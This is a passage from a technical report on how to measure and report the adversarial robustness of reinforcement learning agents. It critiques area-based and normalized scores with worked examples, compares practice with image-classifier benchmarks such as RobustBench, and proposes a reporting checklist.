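| Attacked return at one ε | U(ε) | leaves out all other budgets |
| Return curve | U(ε) at several budgets | may not give a single ranking |
| Normalized area | average of U(ε) from 0 to the largest ε, divided by C | depends on C and on the largest ε |
| Normalized score | 100 · (U − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) | depends on the reference returns R_min and R_max |
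| Minimum over attacks | lowest U among the attacks | falls as a study adds attacks |
| Tail average (CVaR) | mean of the lowest α share of episode returns | needs many episodes |

### Equal areas, opposite behavior

RoAd-RL, the suite by Mohan and colleagues, reports the normalized area as its main result. Here are two hypothetical agents at the suite's five budgets.

| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
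|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 120 |

With straight lines between the points, both agents average 620, so both have a normalized area of 0.62. Agent A loses 40% of its return at the smallest perturbation and nothing more after that, while Agent B is unaffected up to 0.01 and then collapses. B is the better choice for an engineer who expects errors of up to 0.01, and A is better if the expected errors are 0.05, but the normalized area doesn't reflect this difference.

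The area also depends on how the budgets are spaced. In this example, the returns at 0.025 and 0.05 get 65% of the weight in the average, and those at 0.005 and 0.01 get only 30%. The range of budgets affects the area even more. Suppose each agent's return stays constant from 0.05 to 0.1.

| Range of ε | Area, agent A | Area, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.025 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
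| 0 to 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

A paper that prints the five returns avoids this problem, and it needs only four more numbers per agent.

### Area scores of 1.471 and −16.7

Dividing by the clean return is a bigger problem when an agent is weak. On LunarLander, RoAd-RL's undefended PPO agent has a higher area score than its DQN agent under every attack. The last two columns convert the scores to points, using each agent's best average reward over 200 training episodes (273.4 for DQN and 122.5 for PPO) as a rough substitute for its clean return.

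| Attack | DQN, area score | PPO, area score | DQN, points | PPO, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.793 | 1.282 | 217 | 157 |
| PGD | 0.848 | 1.428 | 232 | 175 |
| JSMA | 0.920 | 1.471 | 252 | 180 |

DQN is ahead in points under all three attacks. Mohan and colleagues warn that PPO's scores above 1 "should not be interpreted as genuine robustness" and suggest that small perturbations sometimes act as helpful noise for a weak agent. Sampling error aside, a score above 1 shows only that the attack failed. It cannot describe the worst case, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged, and the worst-case return therefore cannot exceed the clean return.

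Outlier clipping, a defense that limits unusual readings, reduces the same PPO agent's score to −16.7 under JSMA. If the agent's clean return were 122.5, this score would mean an average return of about −2,050 points. A random policy earns about −214 on continuous-action LunarLander, according to Chen and colleagues. The clean return was therefore probably much lower than 122.5, which is consistent with a note in the results table that this agent performs near a random baseline.

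If the clipped agent played about as badly as a random policy, its clean return was about 13 points. The score of 1.471 would then represent a gain of six points, and the score of −16.7 a loss of about 227 points. The SAC agent lost more than 500 points to outlier clipping, but its score under JSMA is only −0.851.

When the clean return is negative, a higher ratio of attacked to clean return means worse performance. For example, a Pong agent whose return falls from −5 to −15 under attack has a ratio of 3.

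Researchers can correct any return curve by replacing each point with the lowest return found at that budget or a smaller one. A perturbation within 0.01 is also allowed at 0.025, so this running minimum is an upper bound on the worst-case return at each budget, and computing it requires no new experiments. The undefended PPO scores could then not exceed 1, although the corrected curve would still be of little use for judging an agent that barely plays.

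### Fixed reference returns

RobustRLlib avoids this dependence on a weak agent's clean return by using fixed reference returns. The next table shows its normalized score for the best lowest returns in the study by Andam and colleagues. The conversion is approximate because Andam and colleagues do not name their environment version.

| Task and agent | Lowest attacked return | Share of clean return | Normalized score |
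|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,802 | 96% | 41 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,487 | 57% | 46 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,644 | 83% | 101 |

The share reflects how much performance an attack removes, and the score measures how much is left. HalfCheetah has the highest share because its agent loses almost nothing under attack, but it has the lowest score because that agent is slow compared with the expert whose return of 12,135 counts as 100.

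A score of 100 also means different things on different tasks. It is an expert's return on the three robots above, the official threshold for solving the task in CarRacing, and one trained agent's clean return on LunarLander. A ten-point difference in score equals 35 points of return on LunarLander and 1,242 on HalfCheetah. An average over tasks therefore depends partly on how hard each reference return is to reach.

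Atari researchers have long had a similar convention. They usually report human-normalized scores, where 0 is a random player's score and 1 is a human's, averaged over many games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) says that some papers test on only a subset of the games to save computing time, and that the choice of games can dramatically change the ranking of methods. The Atari robustness results in earlier sections cover three or four games each. The same paper recommends tuning methods on one set of games and testing them on another, which it says has become less common.

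### The minimum over attacks and the tail of the returns

The minimum over attacks suits a worst-case claim better than the average, because authors could raise an average by adding weak attacks.

For classifiers, it is better to take the minimum over attacks separately for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an adversary who can choose between them for each image reduces accuracy to 0%. The same method works for a Hopper agent if the simulator and policy are deterministic. Replaying a recorded attack from the same starting position then gives the same return, so researchers can take the lowest return for each starting position and average the results.

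Taking the lowest score across attacks in each episode can give too low a result if chance affects the episode. Suppose two attacks each leave an agent with 1,000 or 3,000 points, with equal probability and independently of each other. Both attacks average 2,000. The lower of the two scores averages 1,500, but an adversary that has to pick an attack in advance cannot achieve this. With sticky actions or a random policy, a study should first average several runs of each attack from the same start, then take the minimum.

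Tail averages summarize an agent's worst episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10%, for example, is the mean return of the worst tenth of episodes. Suppose agent C always earns 2,000 under attack, while agent D earns 2,500 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean return of 2,000, but CVaR at 10% is 2,000 for C and 0 for D.

| Summary | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,000 | 2,000 |
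| CVaR at 50% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| CVaR at 10% | 2,000 | 0 |

CVaR shows the falls that an interquartile mean can leave out, but it uses few episodes, only five out of 50 when it covers the worst tenth. RoAd-RL's software can compute CVaR, but its published results table contains only area scores.

The usual learned attackers are trained to lower the average return, so one trained to make the worst episodes worse might reduce CVaR further.

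### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers faced these problems earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) provides a checklist, written after most published defenses had turned out to be weaker than their authors believed. The checklist includes stating the threat model precisely, reporting clean accuracy, adapting attacks to the defense, listing every attack setting, and releasing code and trained models. It also includes plotting attack success against budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds.

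Several tests in the 2019 advice are meant to detect broken attacks. An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step, a larger budget should never help the defender, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference if the attack has converged. RoAd-RL's LunarLander DQN fails the first test because single-step FGSM damaged it more than multi-step PGD. Under the 2019 advice, researchers should fix the PGD attack before drawing conclusions about the agent.

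Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow their list mindlessly, and later work supported the warning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 defenses from leading conferences. All 13 had been tested with attacks meant to be adaptive, and no single strategy would have broken them all.

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced, turned part of this advice into a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 under ℓ2. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence:

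1. PGD with automatic step sizes, aimed at the classifier's usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. None of the attacks needs tuning. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization for each input, because standard attacks can fail on these classifiers even when the classifiers are not robust.

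AutoAttack also raises a warning if Square Attack finds many weaknesses the gradient attacks missed. In one such case, the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% with 30 restarts of Square Attack. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

The leaderboard is still a common reference point, but its fixed settings have critics. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues showed that many models change rank at other perturbation budgets. Poor testing also persists despite the leaderboard. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that evaluations of new attacks often have serious flaws, and it ranks the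 attack programs themselves under a fixed limit on queries to the model.

### What carries over to sequential tasks

A fixed norm and budget carry over easily to reinforcement learning, provided the units are fixed too. The tests for broken attacks also carry over, with some allowance for sampling error, as does the column for the lowest known result. That column would have been useful for SA-PPO on Walker2d, because the lowest returns published for it range from 401 to 2,908.

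RobustBench's standard attack is much harder to copy in reinforcement learning. AutoAttack needs no training, whereas the full search by Andam and colleagues took about 1,382 CPU-hours per agent. RobustBench had more than 120 entries soon after its launch. Testing 120 agents on each of three tasks with the full search would take almost 500,000 CPU-hours, or 57 years on a single processor core.

Robust Sarsa alone would take about 62,000 CPU-hours. A leaderboard could run it on every entry and reserve the full search for agents near the top. It should also run the full search on a random sample of the other agents, since an agent that resists Robust Sarsa may still be vulnerable to PA-AD.

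AutoAttack's warning does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. In the 2026 study, SA-RL, which does not need to see inside the agent, reduced the return more than the gradient-based Robust Sarsa for ten of the 24 agents, sometimes by a tiny margin. This pattern would suggest hidden gradients if the target were a classifier, but here it may mean only that SA-RL plans ahead and Robust Sarsa does not.

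The entry rules would exclude serious methods. A ban on randomness would rule out smoothed agents such as S-DQN, and a ban on zero gradients would rule out the defense by Luu and colleagues, which rounds each observation. To include these methods, a reinforcement learning leaderboard would need attacks adapted to them or a separate category for them.

Accuracy has the same range for every dataset, while returns in reinforcement learning have no common scale. RobustBench uses perturbation budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same, but an agent's observation has no label, so its budget needs a different criterion. One attempt to provide one is to build the perturbation set from a tolerated loss.

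### Checklists for reinforcement learning

As of late 2026, robust reinforcement learning has no widely adopted reporting checklist. The survey and suites discussed earlier mostly offer software and shared tests, which help only authors who use them.

The closest proposal comes from cybersecurity. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which learned agents defend a simulated computer network. They checked five published comparisons for four kinds of information:

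- the exact agent and code
- the random seeds, number of episodes and spread of the results
- the scoring rule and scenario
- the adversary

None of the five stated all four. Changing the adversary alone can change a defender's score substantially. One defender scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against a more aggressive one.

The audit also found that scores varied with the random seed. The official test fixes the environment's seed but not the agent's, and the agent picks its actions partly at random. Identical copies of one agent differed by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, more than the 4.65 points between the top two leaderboard entries. Scores varied even more between training runs. Three runs of one method, using its original training code with some repairs, gave average scores from −317 to −190.

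The ± sign was also ambiguous. One paper reported ±1.42 for one type of agent, using the sign for the spread between three runs of 500 episodes. Rice and colleagues measured a spread of 49 to 83 points between single episodes for the released agent of that type. A reader who thought both figures were the same statistic would badly misjudge how certain the results were.

### A minimal reporting list

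The list below draws on the advice of Carlini and colleagues, the four kinds of information in the CAGE audit, and the problems found in earlier sections. Each item specifies something that a results table would otherwise leave unclear.

| What to print | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| What the adversary alters, the norm, ε, the timing and the adversary's knowledge | Is one paper's test at least as hard as the other's? |
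| The standard deviations behind any rescaled budget | How large is ε in physical units, and is it the same for every agent? |
| Full environment name, package versions, number of inputs and frame skip | Did both papers test the same task? |
| Training length, ε during training, number of runs and rule for choosing the agent | Is this a typical agent or the best of many? |
| Every attack's settings, the number of attackers and any adaptation to the defense | Could a weak search explain a high return? |
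| Clean return and return under each attack, in points, at two or more budgets | Does the result depend on a weak clean agent, one attack or one convenient budget? |
| Number of episodes, seeds for the environment and the agent, and the meaning of ± | Could chance explain the difference? |
| Whether each baseline was retrained, downloaded or copied from another paper | Did the competing methods face the same test? |
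| The trained agents and the return of every test episode | Can others run stronger attacks or compute another statistic? |

Most of this fits in a short paragraph. An invented entry for one agent might read:

> The environment is Hopper-v5 in Gymnasium 1.0, with 11 inputs and one action per 4 simulator frames. The attacker has full access to the network and perturbs every observation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05 or 0.075, measured in standard deviations of the undefended agent's observations (file attached). Training lasted 2 million steps, with ε rising to 0.075, and the reported agent is the median of 15 runs by attacked return. The evaluation used 432 Robust Sarsa and 600 SA-RL attackers per budget (settings attached). Each result is the mean return over 1,000 new episodes, and ± is the standard deviation between episodes.

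Most items on this list only require authors to write down what they already know, but a second budget with its own search for attacks takes a lot of computing time. The main objection to stricter rules is the computing time they require. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning often takes more computing time than researchers have, and that repeated calls for better practice have not stopped misleading claims. Authors who lack the computing time for a full search at the second budget can run a less demanding attack there, provided that they label the result as weaker evidence.

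Full reporting shows when two papers used different tests, such as ε = 0.05 on raw readings and 0.075 on normalized ones, but it does not make their results comparable. If the trained agents are released, someone else can run both through the same test. Otherwise, outsiders have to rebuild the methods first. Carlini and colleagues note that in one large review of image defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them.

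Releasing agents also affects which methods later papers use as baselines. One of the two standard baselines in the cybersecurity benchmark had finished fifth in the original competition, but none of the four teams ahead of it had released code or a trained agent.
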